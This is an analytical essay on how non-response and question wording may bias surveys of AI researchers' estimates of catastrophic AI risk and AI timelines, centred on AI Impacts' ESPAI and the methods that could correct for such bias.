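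AI Impacts offers one comparison of answers, between groups that should differ in how many people recognise the organisers. Recognition should be more common, for example, among those who studied in the United States or who work in industry. If it explained the high numbers, groups with less recognition should give lower ones, but every group the organisers checked had a median of at least 5%. This makes it harder to attribute the result to a few well-connected Americans. The test isn't sensitive, though, because one group could be ten points more concerned than another and have the same median. People who studied in different countries may also disagree about AI for reasons unrelated to recognising the organisers.

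The survey's history is more persuasive. In 2016, when AI Impacts was almost unknown, the median was already 5%, and the response rate was somewhat higher than in later years. Publicity about the later rounds can't have caused the 2016 median, but it could have affected who answered in 2023, after a year in which AI risk had become a common topic of debate.

### Participants who had hardly thought about it

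The answers participants gave in ESPAI don't fit the common suspicion that most of them worry about AI for a living. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, and 55% said that people's concerns about future risks come "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstanding AI research. Asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 39% chose faster progress and 35% chose slower.

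AI Impacts asked participants how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose the top answer, "a great deal", which came with the example "This has been a particular interest of mine". Nearly all researchers who work on preventing an AI catastrophe would pick that answer, so they can't make up much more than a tenth of the sample.

That 10.3% is too small a group to account for the headline result. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, removing them would only lower the share of participants who did so from 58% to 53%, still a majority. AI Impacts goes further and keeps only the participants who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", meaning that it had come up in conversation a few times at most. Their median answer to the extinction questions was also 5%.

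Both calculations deal with people who should count for less. Neither brings back people who never answered. A made-up field of 1,000 researchers shows how a survey can pass both tests and still be badly wrong:

| Group | In the field | Number who answer | Number who answer and give at least 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keen on the subject | 50 | 15 | 15 |
| Have hardly thought about it | 600 | 120 | 72 |
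| Have thought about it and dismissed it | 350 | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 87 |

In this hypothetical example, the response rate is 15% and the published share of answers at or above 5% is 58%, as in the real survey. Enthusiasts make up a tenth of the respondents, and without them the share is 53%. Among people who have hardly thought about the subject, the share is 60%, so their median answer is at least 5%. But if everyone in the field had answered, the share would have been 41%, because most of the third group did not respond.

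The example assumes that researchers who have considered the danger and dismissed it make up a third of the field, and that they are only about a fifth as likely to answer as people who have hardly thought about it. These are strong assumptions, and nobody has shown that either is true. Still, the test can't rule the example out, because sceptics with settled views would not be in the low-interest group. They would choose "a lot", which the survey illustrates as having thought enough "to have my own views on the topic".

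Survey participants who had thought more about the subject gave somewhat higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. AI Impacts uses this to argue that reflection doesn't make people abandon their 5% estimates. That may be right, but the pattern could also appear if people who are already worried read more, or if well-read sceptics refused to take part and left mainly worried people among the well-read respondents.

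Researchers in the low-interest group, who can barely remember thinking about smarter-than-human machines, have little reason to answer or ignore a survey because of their views on them. Their answer of 5% is therefore probably close to what such researchers in general would say, but it may not reflect much of a belief. Someone who has hardly considered the question and has fifteen minutes for the whole survey is more or less making up a number. These answers therefore deserve the least weight as expert judgement, even though non-response bias affects them least.

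### Who was missing

To find out who was missing in 2023, the organisers looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Most groups responded at similar rates, according to Grace and colleagues, but there were some clear exceptions. People working in industry responded at about 61% of the overall rate, women at about 66%, highly cited authors at 69%, and people who studied for their first degree in Asia at 84%.

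These gaps matter only where the groups also differ in their opinions. Women who answered tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but only about one in ten people on the list were women. If women were 20 percentage points less likely than men to give at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, which would be a very large difference, their low response rate would raise the published share by only 0.7 points. The 66% is also rough, because at that rate a sample of 369 respondents would include only about two dozen women.

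People who studied in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, which biased the results in the opposite direction. Those who answered expected HLMI sooner and had higher medians for extinction or disempowerment. AI Impacts notes that the survey would therefore have shown more concern if this group had responded at the same rate as everyone else. This is evidence against the suspicion that non-response inflates the risk figures, though the effect can't be large because the group's response rate was not far below average.

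Highly cited authors were underrepresented among respondents, which may mean that the field's most accomplished people are ignoring the survey. Among those who answered, seniority made little difference to the estimated chance of an extremely bad outcome. If the eminent researchers who didn't answer think like those who did, their absence has little effect on the results.

Any comparison of respondents with non-respondents is limited to what the organisers can look up, which here included employer, first degree and citation count but not views on human extinction. Two professors of the same age at the same university, with equally long publication lists, look the same in this comparison, even if one answered out of concern and the other deleted the email out of irritation. The visible differences between respondents and non-respondents probably shift the result by a few points at most, but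 the comparison can't detect whether opinions affected who responded among people with similar backgrounds.

### Researchers who refuse

Thomas Dietterich, for example, declined after reading the questions, as the critical article in Scientific American mentioned. He is a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose annual conference is one of the six venues on ESPAI's list. Vague wording in an invitation does nothing to keep someone like him in the sample, because he decides after seeing the questions.

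Researchers can have respectable reasons for refusing. For example, participants must assume that HLMI will be built when they answer the question about long-run outcomes, and a researcher who thinks this unlikely may not want to supply a number that newspapers will quote without the assumption. Scientific American also reports a broader complaint about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Critics say this focus distracts from harm that AI already does, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Researchers who agree might feel that filling in the survey would help a cause they oppose.

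The survey's funding won't reassure sceptical researchers, because the 2022 and 2023 rounds were funded by Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both pay for work on catastrophic risks from AI. AI Impacts replies that it has found funding easy to get, so it has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to participants to reduce non-response bias. This is a convincing defence of the organisers' honesty, but it doesn't address the worry that sceptical researchers see who is behind the survey and ignore it.

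The critics could be right even if few people read the questions and quit, as Dietterich did. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 results, argued that researchers who aren't concerned about AI risk may never have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. This fits the finding that 97% of non-respondents never opened it. The bias could arise without any hostility if researchers who find the subject a bit silly, and vaguely remember that this is the extinction survey, are slightly less willing than their colleagues to spend fifteen minutes on it. None of AI Impacts' checks can measure these researchers' opinions.

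The median for the whole list would fall below 5% if at least about 2,500 researchers, or roughly one in six of those who did not respond, refused because of their views. This assumes that all of these refusers put the risk below 5% and that everyone else on the list resembles the participants.

The only direct evidence on how common such refusals are comes from the twelve people who explained why they declined the 2024 survey. Two of them objected to its likely consequences. AI Impacts takes this to suggest that roughly 10% of non-respondents have such reasons, and says the effect on the results would be small. At 10%, the share of the 2023 list giving at least 5% would be 53%, so the median would still be at least 5%. But two out of twelve is 17%, and at that rate the share would be just under half, which would put the median below 5%.

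Neither number is reliable. Even if the twelve were a random sample, two out of twelve would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 48%. The sample was not random, because people with a grievance are more likely to click on a link asking why they are declining. But as AI Impacts acknowledges, people who say they have no time might have found some if they had been more concerned. Some refusers might also have answered 5% or higher.

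The 5% median is therefore more fragile than AI Impacts suggests in calling it "highly implausible" that strongly motivated participants caused the result. There is good evidence against too many worried people having answered, but too few dismissive people may have, and it is not implausible that one in six non-respondents declined because they were dismissive. Far more would have to have done so for concern to be rare. For the share giving at least 5% to fall below a third, about half of all non-respondents would have to have refused because of their views, and every one of them would need an estimate below 5%.

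## How recruitment and wording change the estimate

Several other teams have surveyed AI researchers, or people close to the field, and recruited them differently from AI Impacts. Their surveys should therefore miss different people, which could make them a check on ESPAI's 5%. Their estimates of catastrophic risk range from below 1% to about 50%. But the teams also asked different questions, in different years, of different populations, so nobody can tell how much of that spread comes from non-response.

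### Seven surveys

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent one short questionnaire to four groups of experts. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2019 survey of authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences ESPAI started with. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the risk estimates from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the participants. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, discusses an open question that a UCL team put to more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries. Cian O'Donovan led that survey, which was published in 2025.

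The other three are from 2026. In February the organisers of a summit for AI safety leaders polled the attendees. In March a Harvard audience answered the questions in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In November *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey of AI researchers about whether to slow the technology down.

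| Survey | People it set out to reach | Year | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 549 people in four groups | 2012–13 | 31% | Chance that the long-run effect of HLMI is "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" | Mean 18% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2,652 authors at two 2018 conferences | 2019 | 20% | Chance that the long-run effect of HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" | Median 2% |
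| Forecasting Research Institute | Volunteer experts and superforecasters | 2022 | – | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% (experts), 0.38% (superforecasters) |
| UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation | AI researchers in over 90 countries | Published 2025 | About 4% | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
| AI safety summit | Summit attendees | 2026 | 59 people allowed publication | "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" | Median 25% |
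| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | About 180 people at a book talk | 2026 | 49% answered both before and after | Chance that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment, if companies proceed "largely unimpeded" | Median in the 40–60% range before the talk |
| Sandle | AI researchers | Reported 2026 | – | Whether to slow or stop frontier AI development | More than half in favour |

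### One questionnaire, four groups

Müller and Bostrom's survey shows the effect of recruitment most clearly, because all four groups got the same questions at about the same time. The groups were people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field.

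| Group | Answers | Response rate | 50% chance of HLMI by (median) | Chance of existential catastrophe (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |

The AGI conference attendees gave a risk estimate three times as high as the most cited authors did. They also had the highest response rate and supplied 72 of the 170 responses, which raised the overall mean to 18%. Weighting each group equally would give 14%. Neither figure describes AI researchers in general, because Müller and Bostrom chose the mix of groups.

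Even here, the data can't separate two explanations. People who go to AGI conferences may really be more worried than eminent authors, or the 71 eminent authors who didn't reply may have been more worried than those who did. With 29 answers in one group and 26 in another, a few unusual people could also have shifted a group's mean by several points.

These figures are means, so the appropriate comparison is ESPAI's 2023 mean of 9% for a nearly identical question. The mean among the most cited authors in 2013 was 8%, close to that of the broad field ten years later.

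### The same conferences, a lower median

Zhang and colleagues ran the survey that comes closest to a repeat of ESPAI by a different team. They wrote to every author at the 2018 meetings of the two conferences ESPAI originally sampled and got 524 responses, a 20% response rate. Participants divided their probability among ESPAI's five long-run outcomes. The median for "extremely bad" was 2%, compared with 5% in both the 2016 and 2022 ESPAI surveys.

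All three surveys got responses from between 17% and 21% of the people invited, so the response rates don't support the conclusion that AI Impacts attracts worried people and that a different sender got a truer answer. The definition also changed. ESPAI described machines that can do every task, while most of Zhang and colleagues' participants imagined machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, which is a less powerful technology and perhaps a less frightening one.

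The drop may also be smaller than it looks. Many answers bunch at round numbers, so a small change in opinion, or in who responded, can move the median from 5% to 2%.

Skipped questions were a bigger problem in Zhang and colleagues' survey than in the 2023 ESPAI. Of the 524 people who responded, 214 did not answer the forecasting questions, and the researchers removed another 14 whose answers were inconsistent or unreadable. The remaining 296 are 11% of those invited. The question about long-run outcomes had 373 answers, including some from people who had also taken part in 2016. Respondents had fewer influential publications than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities, but the researchers saw no "concerning levels of response bias". Like AI Impacts' check, theirs compared careers, so it could not show whether respondents and non-respondents held different opinions.

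Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 participants from 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers, which ESPAI's published comparisons do not do. Because these 49 people answered both times, a change in who responded can't explain a shift in their answers. Their combined date for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, while the estimate from newly recruited authors was 2060, close to the 2016 result of 2058. But the group is so small that chance could account for its 14-year shift, and its members had selected themselves twice by choosing to answer each survey. People who took their first degree in Asia made up 29% of those who ignored the second invitation and 14% of those who accepted it.

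### A worry is not a probability

The UCL result seems to contradict the 2023 ESPAI. In the UCL survey, 3% of researchers named existential risk when asked what worried them most, while 38% of ESPAI participants gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance.

AI Impacts has criticised the UCL team's sampling for its 4% response rate, the lack of any reported effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, an unclear process for choosing whom to invite, and the apparent exclusion of 20% of completed surveys. AI Impacts was defending its own survey against a larger rival, but these complaints are reasonable. However, they don't explain the result. Suppose researchers whose main worry is existential risk were only a third as likely as others to answer. By the selection-ratio formula, their true share would still be under 9%. For their true share to be 38%, they would have to be about one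 twentieth as likely to answer.

The question explains much more of the difference between the two surveys. A researcher can think there is a 10% chance of catastrophe this century and still worry most about misinformation, which is certain and happening now. If every researcher held that view, ESPAI would report a median of 10% and the UCL team would report that nobody named existential risk. More than half of ESPAI's 2023 participants said that AI-driven misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern, so the two sets of answers are quite consistent. The UCL team's headline answer to whether researchers are concerned about an existential threat, "Our survey suggests not", goes too far, because a question about a researcher's top worry doesn't record any others.

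Dietterich, who refused to take part in ESPAI, makes the opposite complaint about wording. He told Scientific American that many of the questions come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he argues that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens it. His objection has some merit, because naming extinction in a question reminds every respondent of it. But open questions aren't neutral either, since respondents leave out risks they would take seriously if reminded of them.

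AI Impacts points out that half of its participants answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction even as an example. This partly answers Dietterich, because participants who have just rated ordinary dangers are at least thinking about more than one kind. But the later question still names the outcome and asks for its probability.

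Wording and recruitment also affect survey results about AI policy. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten researchers in the UCL survey opposed developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% favoured it. In November 2026, Sandle reported that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. Researchers may be turning against the technology after a year of public argument about extinction and resignations at leading companies, but comparing these two percentages can't establish that, because they measure different opinions. Someone who likes the present pace would oppose both going "as quickly as possible" and slowing down. The 2026 figure also means little unless we know who was invited and what fraction replied. A majority would be important news if the sample was broad, but not if people took part because they were alarmed.

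### Audiences that chose the subject

The two highest estimates in the table come from people who had shown an interest in catastrophic AI risk before anyone surveyed them. Summit attendees had built careers around it, accepted an invitation to an event about it, and then agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. Their 59 answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. That median is a fair summary of the group's views but useless as an estimate for AI researchers in general.

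Their question was also broader than ESPAI's. It covered extinction or disempowerment from any cause before 2100, and one respondent said that most of their probability came from indirect routes such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% and considered permanent disempowerment the larger danger. If the whole group had answered ESPAI's question, their median would probably still have been far above 5%, but it might not have been 25%.

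The Harvard event was a talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is also one of the survey's two authors. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, only eight were faculty or academic researchers. The paper lists several possible explanations besides self-selection for the gap between this audience and ESPAI: a different population, more than two years of AI progress, the instruction to assume that companies face little interference, and the answer format.

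ESPAI participants type any percentage, whereas the Harvard audience chose among seven ranges. Only the first range, labelled "very unlikely or impossible", was below 5%, so someone who believed the risk was 2% had to pick the most extreme option. People who dislike extreme options may well have chosen the next range up.

Another question avoids the wording problem because three groups were asked about the same statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the Harvard audience agreed, compared with 70% of US voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. If the audience and the undergraduates had come from a single population, people who agreed would have had to be about 20 times as likely as people who disagreed to appear in the audience's results. The two groups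 came from different populations, and the surveys were two years apart, but that ratio is still far larger than any discussed for ESPAI. It shows that a self-selected audience can be very unrepresentative of the community around it.

After the talk, the median estimate rose into the 60–80% range. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it, all within about an hour. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised theirs. The same people answered before and after, so selection can't explain the change. Some may have found the argument convincing, and others may have felt some pressure to agree. Either way, people who have hardly considered the question don't have a firm estimate for a survey to record.

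### Percentages and odds

The institute that ran the tournament found that wording had a much larger effect. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years. Considering all causes, experts gave a median chance of 20% for a catastrophe by 2100 and 6% for extinction, while superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median for extinction was 5%.

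In a follow-up with the same sample of graduates, the team first showed people examples of unlikely events, including a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then asked for the chance of extinction as "1 in X". The median dropped from 5%, or 1 in 20, to about 1 in 15 million. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) puts the difference at 750,000-fold.

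No plausible amount of non-response could explain the difference between the two forms. Reticence doesn't explain it either, because the graduates had no more reason to hide their views on one form than on the other. Most of them seem to have had no number in mind and to have built one from whatever the form suggested. People tend to write numbers between 1 and 99 in a blank percentage box, and numbers in the hundreds of thousands after seeing a list that includes lightning deaths. The result doesn't show which answer was closer to their real opinion.

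The follow-up changed both the examples and the format, and readers of the institute's announcement disagreed about which change affected the answers. One thought that people associate odds with lotteries and percentages with elections, so the odds format alone would produce low answers. Another suspected the examples and proposed using odds for ordinary events, such as a 1-in-6 chance of rolling a five. If the answers stayed low, the format would be responsible.

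The college graduates' answers fit poorly with AI Impacts' argument that people with a minuscule real estimate would type 0 or 1 instead of 5. Half of the graduates typed 5% or more, and half gave odds of 1 in 15 million or less in the second format. Unless these halves were almost entirely different people, many of those who gave odds in the millions had earlier typed well over 1%.

AI researchers are more used to probabilities than the average graduate, which should make their answers less sensitive to format. A member of the institute's staff, writing in a personal capacity, guessed that the change of format would have affected tournament participants less than the public, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are fluent in probability. The first reason applies poorly to ESPAI, where many participants had barely thought about the subject. The effect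 on experts could also be smaller than on the public and still be large. As one reader replied, experts' answers could fall by four orders of magnitude and still fit the staff member's guess, a drop that would take ESPAI's 5% to 1 in 200,000.

ESPAI's three versions of the extinction question produced similar medians, which shows that small changes to the described event make little difference. AI Impacts presents this as evidence that the finding is robust, but participants answered all three versions with a percentage, so the results don't show whether the estimate would change if half of them had to answer in odds.

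The tournament also has a recruitment problem. About 42% of its experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement pointed to dropout rates of 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters, and suggested that experts willing to spend months debating human extinction are unusually open to strange ideas. This suggestion is speculative, but it would help explain why experts put the probability of extinction from AI at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Expertise would also help explain the gap, and the tournament can't separate the two effects, even though all participants answered the same questions in the same months.

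### When the subject is dates

Timeline forecasts also depend on wording. Surveyors can ask how likely HLMI is within 20 years, or in how many years its chance will reach 50%. Someone with a settled view would give consistent answers to both. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, respondents asked the second question gave timelines 57% shorter than those asked the first. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts timelines by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition stays the same.

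Sometimes a survey's published result doesn't match the question respondents were asked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* comes from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of scientists, industry leaders, economists and forecasters surveyed monthly. In 2025 the institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw* points out that the survey had asked what percentage of panel members would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of colleagues to call it rapid, would have answered 23%.

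Two kinds of selection also affect predicted dates before any survey begins, because people who expect AI soon are more likely to enter the field and more likely to publish a date. The two effects multiply. Suppose half of all science students expect human-level AI within 30 years, and that they are twice as likely as the others to go into AI. They will make up two thirds of the field. If they are then twice as likely as their colleagues to publish a prediction, they will write 80% of the published ones. A survey with a perfect response rate would bring their share back down to two thirds, because it would include researchers who would not have volunteered a date, but it could not bring it down to half, because it would still include only people who had entered the field.

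Researchers tried to measure these effects in the 2010s, using collections of old predictions. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published the analysis of 95 predictions that Sarma and colleagues cite. More than a third of the predictions placed human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Experts' dates were similar to everyone else's, which is some evidence against the idea that optimists enter the field, since AI researchers would then expect earlier dates than outsiders. Selection among the outsiders weakens this evidence, because those who publish a date are probably more excitable.

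AI Impacts later analysed an updated version of the same collection and separated AGI researchers from other people working in AI. The AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner. The gap was about five years between the most optimistic members of each group and at least 60 years between the least optimistic. AI Impacts took this as a sign that choosing a speciality can bias a group's forecasts by decades, a larger effect than it estimated for publication bias. Both estimates are rough, and part of the gap may come from what AGI researchers learned on the job rather than from bias.

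By 2018 AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions of AI timelines. Zhang and colleagues found 19 surveys on the subject, going back to 1972, and the combined forecast from each fell after 2030. Most of those published since 2016 fell between 2040 and 2070. These are now historical figures. In February 2026, the AI safety summit's attendees gave a median date of 2033 for AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. That is 14 years earlier than the 2023 ESPAI's date of 2047, but the attendees had seen two more years of progress, were asked about an easier target than "every task", and had chosen to work on AI safety.

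Career choice may push estimates of risk in the other direction. According to the Harvard survey, people who think a technology is likely to end in disaster may avoid building it, and researchers may also be optimistic about how easily they can make it safe. People who expect powerful AI soon have a reason to join the field, but those who also expect it to be catastrophic have a reason to stay out, except for the minority who join to prevent the catastrophe. A survey of AI researchers could therefore put the arrival of powerful AI too early and its danger too low, even if everyone invited replied.

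## Adjusting for researchers who did not answer

Survey organisers can try to correct a figure for non-response by giving extra weight to answers from under-represented groups, or by treating late respondents as a guide to people who never replied. They can also follow up with a small random sample of non-respondents until nearly all of them answer, or randomly vary the payment for taking part and see whether the answers change. The first two methods use data the organisers already have, but they rely on guesses about the 85% who did not answer. The other two collect new evidence about some of those people. The published ESPAI figures include none of these corrections.

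### Weighting

To weight a survey, the organisers need to know how common some trait is among all the researchers invited, and which respondents have it. They then weight each answer by the number of people it represents. Suppose they invite 30 researchers in industry and 30 in academia, and three from industry and five from academia answer. Each industry answer then counts for ten people and each academic answer for six.

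| Group | People on the list | Answers, in per cent | Weight of each answer | Group median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 30 | 1, 5, 20 | 10 | 5% |
| Academia | 30 | 0, 2, 5, 10, 30 | 6 | 5% |

Weighting lowers the mean from 9.1% to 9.0% and leaves the median at 5%. No other weights would have moved the median, because at least half of each group answered 5% or more and at least half answered 5% or less, and the same is true of any mixture of the two groups. When the groups' medians differ, weighting can move the overall median, but only within the range between them. For example, if the three industry answers had been 20%, 20% and 40%, the weights would have raised the median from 15% to 20%.

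Industry researchers were much less likely than academics to respond to the 2023 ESPAI, but Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% for both groups on the question about long-run outcomes and on the extinction questions. Correcting for the low industry response rate therefore can't change the headline figure.

Region has more effect, at least on timelines. People in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, and respondents who took their first degree there expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. They supplied 624 of the 1,609 HLMI forecasts that Grace and colleagues break down by region, or 39%. If this group also responded at 84% of the average rate, its true share is 39% divided by 0.84, or 46%. Giving its forecasts seven more points of weight makes the average about 0.8 years earlier, which would move the 2047 date to roughly 2046.

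This correction is approximate, because the combined forecast averages whole probability curves and people who live in Asia are not quite the same group as people who studied there. But it is small, since the group's share would have to be wrong by 45 percentage points to bring the date forward by five years. The same weights could only raise the extinction estimate, because the Asian-educated group's median was 10% and the North American and European medians were 5%.

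Weighting assumes that within each group, the people who answered have similar views to those who didn't. In the example, each industry response counts ten times, once for the respondent and nine times for colleagues who didn't answer. If only the most worried industry researchers respond, this weighting makes the error worse.

*Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) tested several corrections for non-response on a Norwegian survey. In April 2020 Norway's statistics agency invited a random sample of adults to answer questions about work during the first COVID-19 lockdown, and 47% of those it invited online took part. The agency also held official records of earnings and employment for everyone it invited, including those who did not respond, so the researchers could compare each corrected estimate with the truth. Weighting by features of people's home municipality made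 little difference. Weighting by age, sex, immigration status and schooling often increased the bias. In the group offered the most money to take part, the estimated rate of job loss was 2.1 percentage points too high before this weighting and 4.6 points too high after it. More elaborate methods, including machine learning, did no better.

Norwegian adults, like the Americans in the vaccine surveys, are only loosely comparable to AI researchers, so weighting might not backfire in the same way for ESPAI. But the Norwegian researchers had good data on individuals and still could not remove most of the bias. AI Impacts has less of this data, because it looked up background details for only a sample of the people on the list.

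### Late respondents as stand-ins

Late respondents might be a useful guide to non-respondents, since someone who answers only after three reminders nearly didn't answer. There would be many late respondents to study, because reminders roughly doubled the response rate in 2022, according to AI Impacts.

Suppose that in a survey with a 15% response rate, half of the respondents are early and half are late. Among the early ones, 60% put the risk at 5% or more, and among the late ones 54% do. If the people who never answered are like the late respondents, the share among everyone invited is 54%. If they differ from the late respondents by as much as the late ones differ from the early ones, their share is 48%, and the share among everyone invited is 49%. The median estimate is at least 5% on the first assumption and below 5% on the second, and the survey's answers can't show which is right.

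*A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) develops the second version, which extrapolates from the difference between early and late respondents to people who never respond. This method needs no background information about non-respondents and no randomised payments.

The Norwegian survey is a reason to be careful about any such extension. People who answered after the last general reminder had lower earnings and employment than those who answered before it. Higher payments had roughly the opposite effect, bringing in people who had earned more before the lockdown. Dutz and colleagues conclude that there were two kinds of non-respondent: passive ones, who never saw the invitation, and active ones, who saw it and decided that answering wasn't worth their time.

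Late respondents are a plausible guide to passive non-respondents. In Norway, survey participants as a whole earned more than the population, and late respondents earned less than participants as a whole, so they correctly indicated the direction of the bias. Passive non-respondents may also be the majority of non-respondents in ESPAI, where 97% of those who didn't answer never opened the survey.

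However, the researchers who could substantially change the 5% median are those who deliberately refused to take part. Dietterich read the ESPAI questions and objected to them, so another email would presumably not have changed his mind. If refusers like him never respond, even late, early and late answers could match while the survey missed a large group of sceptics. A match would mainly show that people who were busy or had strict spam filters do not have unusual opinions.

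Comparing early and late answers also requires people's opinions to stay the same in between. Dutz and colleagues note that this is a safer assumption for facts about the past, such as last year's earnings, than for beliefs about the future. The assumption may be reasonable for the 2023 ESPAI, because the main survey was open for only nine days. Grace and colleagues don't report a comparison of early and late answers. One would be useful, mostly because a large difference would be a warning sign.

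### Following up a random few

A better method is to choose some non-respondents at random and make a much bigger effort to reach them, by telephone, through colleagues or with a large payment. Survey statisticians call this two-phase sampling. If $f$ is the original response rate, $p_R$ the share of original respondents who are concerned, and $p_S$ the share in the follow-up sample, the estimate for the whole list is

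$$f\,p_R + (1-f)\,p_S.$$

In the 2023 ESPAI, $f$ was 0.15 and $p_R$ was 58%. Suppose the organisers had drawn a random sample of 400 from the 15,681 people who did not answer, and all 400 had then taken part. If 45% of them gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, the estimate for the whole list would be 0.15 × 58% + 0.85 × 45%, or 47%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. This method doesn't require knowing why people did not answer, because the random sample represents all of them, including those who refused.

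The cost of following up non-respondents hardly depends on how many there are, because a sample of 400 gives nearly the same precision whether it is drawn from 5,000 people or 50,000. Paying 400 people $200 each would cost $80,000, and if each took two hours of staff time to find and persuade, the work would occupy one person for about five months. By comparison, paying every 2023 participant $50 would have cost about $139,000. Paying all 15,681 non-respondents $200 each would cost over $3 million, so the organisers would follow up only a sample.

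The difficulty is getting everyone in the sample to answer. If 60% of the 400 took part, the survey would still have no information about 34% of the original list. If 45% of those who answered were concerned, as supposed before, the worst-case method would put the true share between 32% and 66%. That range is much narrower than the original 9% to 94%, but it still doesn't show whether a majority is concerned.

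Higher payments may not be enough to get non-responders to answer. After the 2023 results came out, a critic proposed surveying a random sample of about 4,000 researchers and paying each of them much more, perhaps $100. Katja Grace replied that the organisers had tried $100 "last year" and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". This was probably in the 2022 round, since the 2023 offer was $50. The critic found the result hard to believe and asked whether it was statistically significant. AI Impacts' description of the 2022 methods doesn't mention the trial, so it's unclear how many people received the offer or what the organisers compared it with. The trial is weak evidence that high payments put researchers off, but it suggests that doubling the $50 payment would not greatly raise the response rate. A payment several times larger, or a personal call from a respected colleague,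 might still work.

A follow-up that only partly succeeds can increase bias. J-PAL, a research centre that runs experiments on poverty, used to advise that raising the response rate in a subsample and giving it extra weight "will reduce bias". It changed its advice after the Norwegian results. In that survey, 46% of people offered nothing took part, and their average earnings before the lockdown were 18% above the population's. Among people given the best offers, 52% took part, but their average earnings were 30% above the population's. Among AI researchers, a large payment might mostly attract students, for whom $200 is a lot of money, and miss the well-paid company researchers whom the follow-up most needed to reach.

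### Paying people at random

Organisers can detect selection in who responds by randomly assigning the payment they offer. Two randomly chosen groups hold the same opinions on average before anyone contacts them. If the group offered more responds at a higher rate and gives different answers, then the opinions of those who respond must depend on the offer, and at least one group's answers misrepresent the full list of researchers being surveyed.

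The Norwegian agency gave people different chances of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Among people with no chance of winning, 45.7% took part, and 7.5% of those participants had applied for unemployment benefit since the lockdown. Among people with a 7% or 10% chance, 51.6% took part and 10.4% had applied. The difference looks small, but only about six people in every hundred responded because of the better offer, and they account for all of it. Their own rate follows from the response rates $r$ and the shares $q$ in the unpaid group (0) and the paid group (1):

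$$\frac{r_1 q_1 - r_0 q_0}{r_1 - r_0} = \frac{0.516 \times 0.104 - 0.457 \times 0.075}{0.516 - 0.457} \approx 0.33.$$

About a third of the people who took part only because they were paid had applied for benefits, compared with one in thirteen of those who took part without payment. Dutz and colleagues made this calculation without official records, so organisers could use the same method in a survey of opinions, where no records exist.

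The comparison also assumes that payment changes who answers without changing what they write, and that it doesn't drive away anyone who would have answered for free. If Grace's $100 offer did lower the response rate, the second assumption failed there. A difference between the groups would be evidence of non-response bias, but matching answers would not rule it out, because researchers who would refuse at any price are missing from both groups.

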